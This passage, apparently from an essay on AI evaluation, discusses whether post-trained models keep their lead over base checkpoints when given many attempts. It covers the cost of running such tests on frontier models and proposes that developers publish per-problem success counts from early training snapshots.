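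Most of the coverage studies therefore used open models with up to about 35 billion parameters. It isn't clear in which direction their results would change for frontier models. Oh and colleagues found that larger base models needed fewer attempts to overtake their post-trained versions, which suggests that the crossover might come even earlier in the largest models. But frontier developers may train for much longer and on a much wider range of tasks. Zhu and colleagues' agents also kept their lead at every number of attempts tested. Extending either result to a model like Astra would be guesswork.

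Cost is another obstacle. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $26.54 per task for Fable 5.2. At that rate, giving one model 128 attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $340,000. Testing the starting checkpoint would require a similar budget and a harness that lets it use tools.

Unlike outsiders, developers have access to earlier versions of their models. Anthropic states in its system card for Fable 5.1 that it keeps snapshots from various points in training, although it reports results from the final ones unless it says otherwise. It could run an early snapshot and the final model on a few dozen problems and publish the number of successes on each problem, without releasing any weights. If the company preferred not to publish the results itself, an outside evaluator could run the same test under a confidentiality agreement and report only the counts.
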